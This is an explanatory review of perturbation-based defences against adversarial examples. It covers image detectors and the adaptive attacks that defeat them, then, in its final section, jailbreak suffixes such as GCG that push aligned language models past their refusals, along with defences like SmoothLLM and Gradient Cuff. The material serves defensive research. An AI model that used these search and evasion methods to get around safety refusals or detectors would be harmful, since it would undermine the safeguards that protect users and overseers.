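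All six methods restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images without any defense. When Dziedzic and Krishnan plotted accuracy against the straight-line distance between an image and its changed copy, the six curves peaked at nearly the same distance. The pixel changes followed very different distributions, but this made little difference to the recovery, which depended more on the distance.

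The curves peak because stronger changes also destroy information about the object. On clean CIFAR-10 images, uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel left accuracy at 92.6%, while noise of up to 0.1 cut it to 70.7%. Accuracy was 91.9% when colour depth was reduced to four bits and 87.4% at two bits. With random noise, a defender can also gain some accuracy by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most frequent label. About 16 copies gave a fairly strong defense.

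This result applies to small alterations spread over the picture. Feature squeezing had already shown that colour reduction works less well when an attack changes only a few pixels. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that neither colour reduction nor removing fine detail stopped attacks that rotate or shift the picture. The kind of defence matters again when the attack isn't a faint pattern that the defence can disrupt.

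They then looked for the cause of the fragility. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured how steeply the loss for each of the ten labels changed with the pixels. The predicted label had the smallest slope at 99% of the natural images but only 1% of the attacked ones. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature, were also about ten times larger on average at attacked images, though the average score drop depends on the sum of the eigenvalues.

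### Counting the steps to a new label

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses an attack program to gauge how close an image lies to the decision boundary. If the image is close, an attack should change its label quickly. The detector runs an iterative attack on the image, counts the steps until the label changes, and treats a low count as suspicious. Estimating the distance to the boundary with an existing method, CLEVER, took up to 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while counting steps took far less.

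One version of the detector needs only natural images. It records how many steps they take and flags any image whose step count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below their average, which should produce about 10% false positives. If natural images took 60 steps on average with a standard deviation of 20, the threshold would be about 34 steps. The full detector runs four attacks and flags an image if at least two give suspicious results. Depending on the attack used to create the images, it detected 96% to 100% of attacked images on ImageNet, with 11.8% false positives, and 71% to 99% on CIFAR-10, with 9.8% false positives.

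The variation closely follows how close to the boundary each attack leaves its images. The table gives CLEVER's average estimate of that distance on CIFAR-10 and the AUROC Zhao and colleagues got by counting the steps of one attack, the basic iterative method.

| Images | Estimated distance to another label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.385 | – |
| One fixed-size step (FGSM) | 0.274 | 0.712 |
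| Many small steps (BIM) | 0.033 | 0.864 |
| Few pixels changed (JSMA) | 0.013 | 0.955 |
| Short alteration (Carlini–Wagner) | 0.0005 | 0.998 |

The one-step attack, which doesn't search for the decision boundary, produced images almost as far from it as natural ones. The classifier was also weak, with 80.3% accuracy on test images, so many natural images were easy to attack too.

*Attack as Defense* flags images that need few steps, which catches attacks that stop near the boundary. The two-sided test uses step counts to flag images that need many, which catches attacks that have gone deeper to survive noise. The results also depend on which label the tester counts steps toward. For an attacked image, the nearest other label is usually the true one. On CIFAR-10, natural images were about 770 times as far from any other label as Carlini–Wagner images were, but only 4.7 times as far from the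 label that the classifier considered least likely.

### Whether optimization causes the instability

Dziedzic and Krishnan suggest that the instability arises from the optimization that generates adversarial examples. A simpler explanation is that many attacks stop as soon as they succeed. In their conclusion, Dziedzic and Krishnan themselves call the recovery of correct labels an "obvious corollary" of how close adversarial examples lie to correctly classified images.

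Low confidence near the boundary could also explain the measured slopes and curvatures. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and the difference between their raw outputs changes linearly with the pixels. The loss for the leading label, whose probability is p, then has a slope proportional to 1 − p and a curvature proportional to p(1 − p). An attacked image just past the boundary might have p = 0.6, and a natural image p = 0.99. The slope would be 40 times larger at the attacked image and the curvature 24 times larger, although the difference in raw outputs has no curvature. The curvature of the probability itself would be about five times larger. A tenfold difference in curvature therefore doesn't prove that there is an unusual peak.

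The results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation. A detector that used only the slope of the loss reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against attacks that alter the image as little as possible. Against PGD, which can continue past the boundary, it reached only 0.64 to 0.88. Dziedzic and Krishnan likewise found that the unusual pattern of slopes was more common when the attack altered the image less.

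But in Roth and colleagues' experiments, attacked images lay slightly farther from the boundary than natural ones, so early stopping can't explain their results. Their detection rate stayed nearly constant whether the attack ran for 10 steps or 1,000. When they weakened the attack by keeping only a random share of its pixel changes, the images became harder to detect. If closeness to the boundary were the only cause, weaker attacks should have been easier to detect.

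Early stopping probably explains much of the label recovery in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments, but something else must produce the directional shift. The cause could be the search's tendency to find precise arrangements of pixels, or it could be the shape of the wrong class's region, which would affect any image there, whether or not an attack produced it. To separate these possibilities, researchers could compare attacked images with photographs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, matched for confidence and distance from the boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan's comparison of slopes used only natural images that the classifier got right.

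### Detectors in 2026

Some recent detectors still rely on fragility, including the CLIP defense of Malik and colleagues, while others use different signals. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) lists comparison across transformed inputs as an existing strategy, but describes its own detector in terms of confidence, entropy and density.

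Also in 2026, *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, applied the idea to WiFi sensing. A person's movements affect the WiFi signals in a room, and a neural network can use measurements of those signals to recognize gestures or activities. An attacker who slightly alters the measurements might make the network classify a gesture that turns on the light as one that opens the door.

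The NoiFi detector perturbs the suspected alteration instead of the whole input. A second network, trained on normal data, reconstructs a clean version of the measurements. Subtracting this version from the input leaves a residue, which should contain any alteration. NoiFi makes five copies of the residue and randomly shuffles the values in each, which keeps the size of every value but destroys the arrangement. The original residue and the copies then pass through the gesture classifier up to its second-to-last layer, which gives 512 features for each. The anomaly score is the average distance between the original's features and those of the copies. Ordinary noise should produce similar features in any order, while a crafted alteration should lose its effect when shuffled. The procedure takes about 10 milliseconds.

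Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on recordings of human activities and of a robot arm's movements. Across four attacks, with and without access to the target network, its AUROC ranged from 0.936 to 1.000 on the human data and from 0.993 to 1.000 on the robot data. The lowest figures came from the one-step attack on the human data. When that attack had full access to the network, NoiFi's AUROC was 0.960, but it detected only 45% of the adversarial inputs at a false positive rate below 1%. An earlier detector, NoiSec, had a higher AUROC of 0.984 on the same inputs but detected only 29% of them.

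The natural baseline in these tests helped NoiFi. The benign inputs contained shuffled versions of the attackers' alterations. This controls for the size of the alteration, but shuffling an already random pattern makes little difference, so these inputs almost had to receive low scores. Shahriar and colleagues therefore also compared one of the iterative attacks with noise that resembles real interference. AUROC was 0.986 for noise with isolated extreme values and 0.979 for noise with short local bursts. On chest X-rays and spoken commands, NoiFi's AUROC was about 0.90 or higher for every attack.

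## Adversarial images built to survive the test

Published detection rates for attacked images mostly come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. In two evaluations, from 2017 and 2020, adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, got past or weakened all 23 defences tested. Those defences included the noise test of Roth and colleagues and the two-sided test in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. Attackers often have to change a picture more to evade a test, so the value of these tests depends partly on how much more.

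### Closing the recovery window

The simplest adaptation is to push the image further past the decision boundary. If a natural image lies 0.75 from a flat boundary, an attack that stops 0.1 beyond the boundary changes the image by 0.85, and moderate noise will often undo the attack. An attack that goes 0.75 beyond the boundary changes the image by 1.5, a little less than twice as much as the first attack, and noise then flips the false label exactly as rarely as it flips the natural image's true label.

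Dziedzic and Krishnan use the term "recovery window" for the range of noise strengths that restores the right label. Pushing the image deeper into the wrong class raises the minimum noise needed but should have little effect on the maximum, which depends on how much noise the classifier tolerates in any image. They traced the window for one ImageNet photograph. The window was fairly wide when the altered image was at a distance of 0.006 from the original. It narrowed as they strengthened the attack, and it closed while the alteration was still too faint to see.

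An attacker doesn't need to know which kind of noise the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan used the Carlini–Wagner attack to alter 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures so that they would keep a wrong label under one kind of change, then applied all six kinds they had studied to them. In the table, each row is the change the attacker planned for, each column is the change the defender used, and each number is the percentage of pictures the classifier then labelled correctly.

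| Attacker planned for | Frequency compression | Fewer colours | Component compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| Frequency compression | 0 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Fewer colours | 4 | 1 | 44 | 47 | 60 | 62 |
| Component compression | 2 | 48 | 1 | 47 | 63 | 66 |
| Gaussian noise | 4 | 49 | 45 | 52 | 62 | 60 |
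| Uniform noise | 3 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 48 | 52 |
| Laplace noise | 3 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 39 | 47 |

Pictures built to survive frequency compression, which drops fine detail, were easy to repair by any other method. Pictures built to survive Laplace noise were the hardest to repair. The attacker could take only one adaptive step, which probably explains why Laplace noise still repaired 47% of the pictures built to survive it. With unlimited steps, the attack reduced accuracy to zero. On ImageNet, accuracy on pictures built to survive Laplace noise was 0.3% to 19% under the three kinds of compression and 30% to 50% under the three kinds of noise.

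These figures count corrected labels. A picture can keep its false label while its score drops enough for a detector to flag it, so an attacker who faces a detector also has to control the score.

### Averaging over the changes

In the 2018 conference version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues call the method of maximizing the average score over random copies "expectation over transformation". The search looks for the altered picture x′ that maximizes

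E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

where x is the original, y is the false label, and t is a random change from the chosen family. The distance d approximates how different two pictures look to a person, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes visible differences. At each step, the program draws some random changes, works out how the pixels should move to raise the objective under each one, and follows the average.

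Athalye and colleagues tested this on pictures and solid objects. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures so that a classifier would give each one a randomly chosen false label. They then made 1,000 copies of each altered and original picture, using random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightening or darkening, and added noise. On average, the classifier gave the false label to 96.4% of the copies of the altered pictures, but the true label to only 70.0% of the copies of the originals. Some of that shortfall comes from originals it already misclassified, since its usual accuracy is 78%. Even so, natural pictures could easily appear more fragile than attacked ones in a test that used these changes.

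For solid objects, the search changes the colour pattern on the surface, and the random changes are to camera position, lighting and background. Across 200 combinations of a 3D model and a false label, the classifier gave the rendered object the false label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average, though some combinations did much worse. The team also 3D-printed two of their designs, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31, and labelled it correctly in ten. It had recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time.

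The more kinds of change an adversarial image must survive, the more it has to be altered. Athalye and colleagues report that an image needs a larger alteration to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together than to withstand only rotations of up to 30 degrees. Solid objects generally needed larger alterations than flat pictures.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner measured how much each detector increased the alteration needed by an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. For detectors that were themselves neural networks, they merged classifier and detector into one function with an extra label, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever the detector flags an image. They ran their usual attack on this merged function. The detectors increased the average length of the alteration by too little for anyone to see. On handwritten digits, it rose from 2.05 without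 a detector to 2.26 and 2.31 with two detectors of this type. On CIFAR-10, a third, which takes the output of the classifier's inner layers as its input, raised it from 0.169 to 0.227.

One of the ten defences blurred the picture by averaging each 3×3 block of pixels. Against attackers who didn't know about it, blurring removed the false label from 80% of images that had only just crossed the boundary. Those attackers could still overcome it by brute force, but they had to alter the image three times as much. Blurring is a fixed calculation, though, so it is equivalent to one more layer at the start of the network. Carlini and Wagner, who knew the exact blur, attacked the network with that layer included and needed no larger alteration than they had without the blur.

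Random perturbation held up better. A detector based on dropout runs the picture through the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flags it if the outputs vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images made by the first attack. Carlini and Wagner then averaged the attack's loss over several versions of the network with random parts switched off, much as expectation over transformation averages over changed pictures. This fooled the detector 98% of the time. The alteration grew to 3.68 on digits, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, and remained invisible.

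Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout test the only one of the ten detection methods that they had not completely broken. An image that fools most of the thinned networks, which are copies with random units switched off, has to be nearly as general as one built to fool a network the attacker can't inspect. Digit images made against one dropout-protected model fooled a separately trained one 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the alteration was 15% larger.

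### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, most people who proposed a defence also tried to break it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that these attacks were usually too weak. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

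The attack on Roth and colleagues' test shows why maximizing the average score is not always enough. The test measures how much noise reduces the predicted label's lead over a rival in raw output. An attack that barely crosses the boundary produces a small lead that noise reverses, while one that keeps raising the false label's score produces a very large lead, but noise removes much of it.

Suppose noise reduces a natural picture's lead from 6 to 5.5, a drop of 0.5. An image optimized for its average score under noise might have a lead of 20 that falls to 15. Nearly every noisy copy keeps the false label, but a detector can still identify the image by its drop of 5. The adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues tried against their own detector has this weakness, and the detector still caught 71.4% of images.

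Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural picture with a different label and altered the attacked image until the classifier's raw outputs for the two matched. The detection rate fell to 17%. A version of the test with ten kinds of noise caught only 10% of the attacked images, because its thresholds had to be looser to keep the false alarm rate constant. When the researchers also averaged the matching objective over noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false alarm rate on natural pictures.

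The two-sided test was harder to attack because it also flags images that lie too deep in the false label's region. Its designers tried an attack that combined four goals in one objective. In the worst case on ImageNet, their detector caught 49% of the images at a false positive rate of 20%, while feature squeezing caught less than 1%. In their experiments, adversarial images that became stable under noise tended to move too far from the boundary, and they concluded that attackers faced a fundamental trade-off.

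Tramèr and colleagues got around it with a simpler search. They made an attacked image x′ that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then blended it with the original x:

αx′ + (1 − α)x

If a blend was stable but too deep, Tramèr and colleagues moved it toward the original, and if it was unstable, they moved it away. Repeatedly halving the interval usually found a blend that passed both checks. Detection fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Images with both properties existed, so the trade-off apparently came from the difficulty of optimizing four goals at once. The detector also measured distance poorly because it counted attack steps whose size varied with the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues think standard steps would probably have worked better.

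The table gives results for these two tests and three of the other defences, one of them in two versions. The results are on CIFAR-10 except where marked.

| Defence | Measure | Original evaluation | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test on the direction of change | Attacked images detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Two-sided test (ImageNet) | Attacked images detected | 49% | 0% |
| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks | Accuracy under attack | 48% | 0% |
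| Averaging over blends with other pictures | Accuracy under attack | 57% | 43.9% |
| Classifier with adversarially trained detectors | Accuracy under attack | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors alone | Accuracy under attack | 55% | 37% |

The blending defence kept 43.9% because its designers had combined it with a robustly trained network, which scored 42.5% on its own. Another defence tests speech recordings by transcribing the first half alone and comparing the result with the first half of the full transcript. Defeating it required a median change of 46 units in the sound wave, on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an unprotected system.

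### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. A detector that can either label a picture or reject it is robust at distance ε on a natural picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects. Tramèr proved that such a detector can be used to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

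Given a possibly altered picture x̂, the classifier runs the detector and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

To see that this works, suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of the original x. The search always finds a picture the detector accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any accepted picture x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. At that distance the detector either rejects a picture or labels it correctly. It accepted x′, so the classifier's answer is correct. If the detector labels x̂ without a search, that label is correct for the same reason.

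By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search makes the classifier too slow to be practical, because it may have to examine an enormous number of pictures. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be. If so, a claim to detect attacks of size ε should be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size ε/2.

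The converse also holds. A detector can use a classifier robust at ε/2 to reject any picture within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If an altered picture within ε of the original passed with a false label, the picture halfway between them would have that label too, because it is within ε/2 of the altered picture. But it is also within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier would not be robust at ε/2.

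Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against alterations of length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. However, many of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and a high detection rate on those is weak evidence that a detector works for every picture within ε. The test of Roth and colleagues was not among the 12. Its results implied 66% accuracy where existing classifiers reached 79%, but an adaptive attack still defeated it, so even plausible claims need testing.

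Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% when the limit was twice as large, at 8/255. The proof requires a true distance metric, so it doesn't cover attacks such as stickers, which people usually measure by area.

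### What noise can guarantee

Noise can also support a proof. Dziedzic and Krishnan list randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, among the defences with proven guarantees. A smoothed classifier labels a picture by majority vote over its noisy copies. Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, with p above one half. Then no alteration shorter than

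R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability.

This is because moving the picture shifts its whole cloud of noisy copies in the same direction. The label loses votes fastest if its region ends at a flat boundary ahead of the picture, perpendicular to the shift, and more slowly if the region has any other shape. If the label starts with a share p of the votes, this flat boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away, and the label keeps its majority until the picture reaches it.

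With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. For a CIFAR-10 picture with pixel values between 0 and 1, this covers any change of up to about 0.01 to every pixel. A tester has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993.

The radius certifies the prediction regardless of where the picture came from. If the classifier labels 99% of an attacked cat picture's noisy copies "oil filter", the picture gets the same radius, 0.58, as an unaltered photograph of an oil filter labeled just as consistently.

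Noise can still force an attacker to make a large change. Suppose a detector rejects every picture whose winning label gets less than 99% of the votes. If the original passes with the right label and the altered picture passes with a wrong one, each is the centre of a region of radius 0.58 where the winning label can't change. Regions with different labels can't overlap, so the pictures must be at least 1.16 apart. This perturbation test therefore comes with a proof, which follows the same logic as Tramèr's converse.

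The guarantee covers only photographs that themselves pass the 99% threshold, and the detector wrongly rejects the rest. The guarantee also requires a classifier that stays accurate under strong noise. The CIFAR-10 network in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which would reduce the guaranteed distance from 1.16 to less than 0.05. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that a network has to train with strong noise to stay accurate under it.

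### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks by including attacked images in its training. By 2022, it and its variants were the only general-purpose defences that had held up over time, according to Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Several groups have applied the same idea to detectors.

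In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested a design with a separate detector for each label, trained to reject altered pictures of anything else. The designers' attack had tried to fool all the detectors at once, although only the one for the predicted label matters. Tramèr's team attacked one label at a time, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11% when the detectors worked alongside a classifier, and from 55% to 37% when they worked alone. More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about another point, so some of the robustness is probably real. Even the 37% was slightly below the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier with no detector.

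Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, leave the classifier unchanged and train only the detector. Their method, RADAR, generates images that try to fool both the classifier and the detector, then updates the detector to recognize them. Raising both losses together can fail because a step that fools one network may undo progress against the other. RADAR uses two attacks designed to avoid this. The first works only on whichever network it hasn't yet fooled, and the second removes the part of each step that would interfere with progress against the other network. Lapid and colleagues report that the training significantly improved the detection of adaptive attacks on three image collections and with six detector designs.

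They also argue that their approach avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary pictures. The classifier keeps its accuracy because nothing changes it, but a detector that rejects ordinary pictures makes the whole system less accurate. Tramèr counts such rejections as errors, and shows that proven trade-offs for classifiers on certain tasks carry over to detectors at half the distance. A detector trained this way may well be stronger than an untrained one, but the reduction still applies to it.

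How well these replies can be judged depends on how good the attacks are. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a check that plants a known weakness in a copy of the defence. They generate pictures at the edge of the permitted distance, keep those that the detector accepts, and retrain the classifier's last layer to give them a different label. Each of these pictures is a successful attack by construction. If the attack used in an evaluation can't find any of them, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

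For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues add a reversed version of the check, in which the attack has to find a picture that the detector flags. This exposes attacks that pass the ordinary check while ignoring the detector. Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed the check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences covered by those eleven evaluations, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

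### Whether a larger change is worth forcing

A test that attackers can pass may still be useful if passing it makes the alteration visible. The evidence for this is mixed and comes mostly from handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner found that a detector based on the density of natural examples raised the average alteration on digits from 2.05 to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice something wrong. On CIFAR-10, none of the ten detectors they tested made the attacked images look different from the originals. Dziedzic and Krishnan closed the recovery window on an ImageNet photograph without visibly damaging it.

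The attack that defeated the two-sided test on ImageNet could change each pixel by up to 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion. The 0% detection rate therefore doesn't show that an invisible alteration would have passed.

An alteration's visibility also matters only if a person looks at the image. A moderator reviewing flagged pictures might notice a strange texture that an automatic filter processing millions of uploads will miss. In many settings the attacker doesn't need a faint alteration. The printed turtle, for example, only has to look like a turtle to people, who may take its odd markings for decoration.

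The added difficulty for the attacker is more useful to the defender when something else already limits the size of the change. If an attacker can alter a picture by at most 1.0 before a second check catches it, a smoothed detector with a guaranteed distance of 1.16 stops every attack on the photographs it covers. If the limit is 2.0, the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack, and the defender has to rely on how hard such images are to find. Tramèr and colleagues' first attack on the two-sided test took several minutes per image because each check ran its own attack, but the halving search made it faster.

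## Jailbreak suffixes under character changes

An attacker can alter an image by amounts too small to see, but the smallest change to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character, so searching for a text that fools a model is much slower. The suffixes that such searches find are usually gibberish, and a few typos often stop them from working.

### What the search rewards

The best-known search program for jailbreak suffixes is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced in 2023. It uses the model's gradients to guess which token replacements in the suffix might help, tests them, and keeps those that make an agreeing reply more likely. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that building one 20-token suffix against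 two models took 513,000 model evaluations. They estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

GCG's suffixes are gibberish because they are scored only on the model's reply. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings, and almost none of them are readable. A search that doesn't score readability will therefore nearly always end at an unreadable string, and searches against reward models can produce gibberish for the same reason. GCG's score also doesn't depend on whether a suffix still works after a typo.

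### One character, several tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, not characters. A common word may have its own token, while an unusual string is split into several. Suppose "studying" is one token and "stud7ing" is three ("stud", "7" and "ing"). Changing that one character replaces one token with three and moves every later token two places along. In an ordinary sentence, the model can usually still identify the word. But GCG's search chooses each token in a suffix for its effect in combination with the others, so one typo can undo several of those choices.

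In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) made GCG suffixes for the chatbot Llama2 that averaged 96 characters. If such a suffix has 20 tokens, each token covers about five characters. Changing ten characters (about 10% of the suffix) at random then affects about eight tokens, while changing ten neighbouring characters affects only about three.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of the split alone by randomly breaking the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces without changing any characters. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on the chatbot Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. A third model, Falcon, showed no drop, but it already complied with 78% of the harmful requests without any suffix. The exact split therefore matters, though about half of the attacks still worked after it changed. Changing characters makes the attacks fail more often, probably because it changes the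 text as well as the split.

### How much success the changes remove

Without a defence, the suffixes in Robey and colleagues' experiments worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama2. The paper reports that changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change. It is unclear which kinds, because the main text lists inserted characters and replaced blocks, while a figure caption lists replacements at scattered places. According to the appendix, these results come from runs that decided the outcome by a vote across two to ten altered copies, so they don't give the success rate of a single altered suffix.

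Another of their experiments can be used to estimate how often a single copy works. It used two copies, each with 10% of its characters changed, and the attack succeeded only if both copies worked. With scattered replacements, it succeeded for 14% of the prompts on Vicuna. If every suffix had the same chance p of surviving, both copies would work with probability p², so p would be 0.37. If some suffixes always survived and the rest never did, 14% of single copies would work. The true rate is therefore between 14% and 37%, which means that most single copies failed but far more than 1% worked.

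Replacing blocks did the least damage. Both copies worked for 40% of the Vicuna prompts, compared with 19% for insertions. Replacing a block changes fewer tokens, and the block can fall entirely within the request, leaving the suffix intact.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG's success on Llama2 falls as the number of changed characters, k, increases. For scattered replacements they fitted the curve

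success rate ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 31% with no changes, 21% after one and 4.4% after six. It never falls below 1.3%. For blocks, the fitted rate was still 9.7% after ten characters, with a floor of 4.3%.

Some of the remaining successes may not be real jailbreaks. In their GCG experiments, Robey and colleagues counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained none of the typical refusal phrases on a list. When they changed many characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the rule counted that reply as a successful attack.

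### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues built on this fragility, adapts randomized smoothing from images to prompts. It makes N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The changes cover the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge program decides which answers are jailbroken. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers. Otherwise it returns one of the others, which disables an attack without having to detect it.

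To calculate how well this works, they assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters differ from the original and works whenever fewer do. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and that SmoothLLM changes M of them at random places. The probability that one copy breaks the attack is then the probability that at least k of the M changes land in the suffix:

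α = Σ C(m_S, i)·C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula leaves out the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.

The average prompt for Llama2 has 168 characters, including a 96-character suffix, so a 5% change alters eight characters. If the suffix fails once five of its characters change, α is only 0.53, because often fewer than five of the eight changes land in the suffix. A 10% change alters 16 characters and raises α to about 0.99.

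The attack fails if at least half of the copies break it, which happens with probability

P = Σ C(N, t)·α^t·(1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. With five copies, at least three must break the attack. If α is 0.8, the defence succeeds 94% of the time, and if α is 0.3, it succeeds 16% of the time. With eleven copies, these figures become 99% and 8%. Extra copies help only when a single copy is more likely than not to break the attack.

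The gradual decline that Kumarappan and Mehrotra found contradicts the assumption of a sharp cutoff. They replace it with the weaker assumption that a copy with at least k changed characters in the suffix still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. The lower bound on α is then the earlier sum multiplied by 1 − ε. On their fitted curve for scattered replacements, six changes are enough for ε = 0.05.

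That ε comes from an average over many suffixes, but each vote concerns a single suffix. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, so a vote of ten copies would stop nearly all attacks. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes always survive and the rest never do, so voting would not help against those 5%. Robey and colleagues' results suggest that such suffixes were rare in their collection, since GCG's success fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama2 with scattered replacements and more than six copies.

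### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

A defender can also look for gibberish directly by measuring a prompt's perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts it. A perplexity of 20 means the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20 on average (the geometric mean). Jain and colleagues set a threshold at the highest perplexity found among ordinary harmful requests and tested GCG prompts on five models. At most 1% of the prompts got past the filter.

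The filter also flagged an average of 6% of harmless instructions, and 9% when it checked the text in short windows. The researchers consider this too many for a filter that blocks whatever it flags, but think it could select prompts for a second check. A perplexity filter needs no altered copies of the prompt and adds hardly any time. It measures how unusual a prompt is, not whether the prompt would still work after a typo.

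Paraphrasing is a much larger perturbation than a typo. When ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before Vicuna saw it, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without a suffix. Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, still complied with 88% after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing removed the suffix's effect but not the model's existing tendency to comply. It also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by roughly 10% to 15%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewriting it.

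### Measuring the slope of refusal

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, perturb the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model instead of its characters. Their score, f(x), is the share of sampled replies to prompt x that are not refusals. The filter first samples ten replies and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise it adds a random vector u, scaled by μ = 0.02, to the representation of every token, samples ten more replies and records the change. After ten such vectors it estimates the gradient as

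g = Σ [(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ]·u

and flags the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold set on harmless prompts. If nine of ten replies comply before the noise and four of ten after it, the term in square brackets is −0.5/0.02, or −25. The full procedure takes 110 replies.

Gradient Cuff can catch a prompt that sits on a slope instead of a peak because it uses the length of the gradient. Slopes cancel out when score drops are averaged.

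Hu and colleagues compared three defences on Vicuna. The table includes two attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, that search for readable prompts. Refusals include those from the defence and those from the model itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Defence | Harmless prompts refused | GCG refused | AutoDAN refused | PAIR refused | MMLU accuracy | Seconds per prompt |
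|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 5.8% | 100% | 1.4% | 24.4% | 48.7% | 0.44 |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 55.6% | 0% | 24.8% | 30.3% | 4.24 |
| Gradient Cuff | 3.4% | 89.2% | 49.2% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 4.59 |

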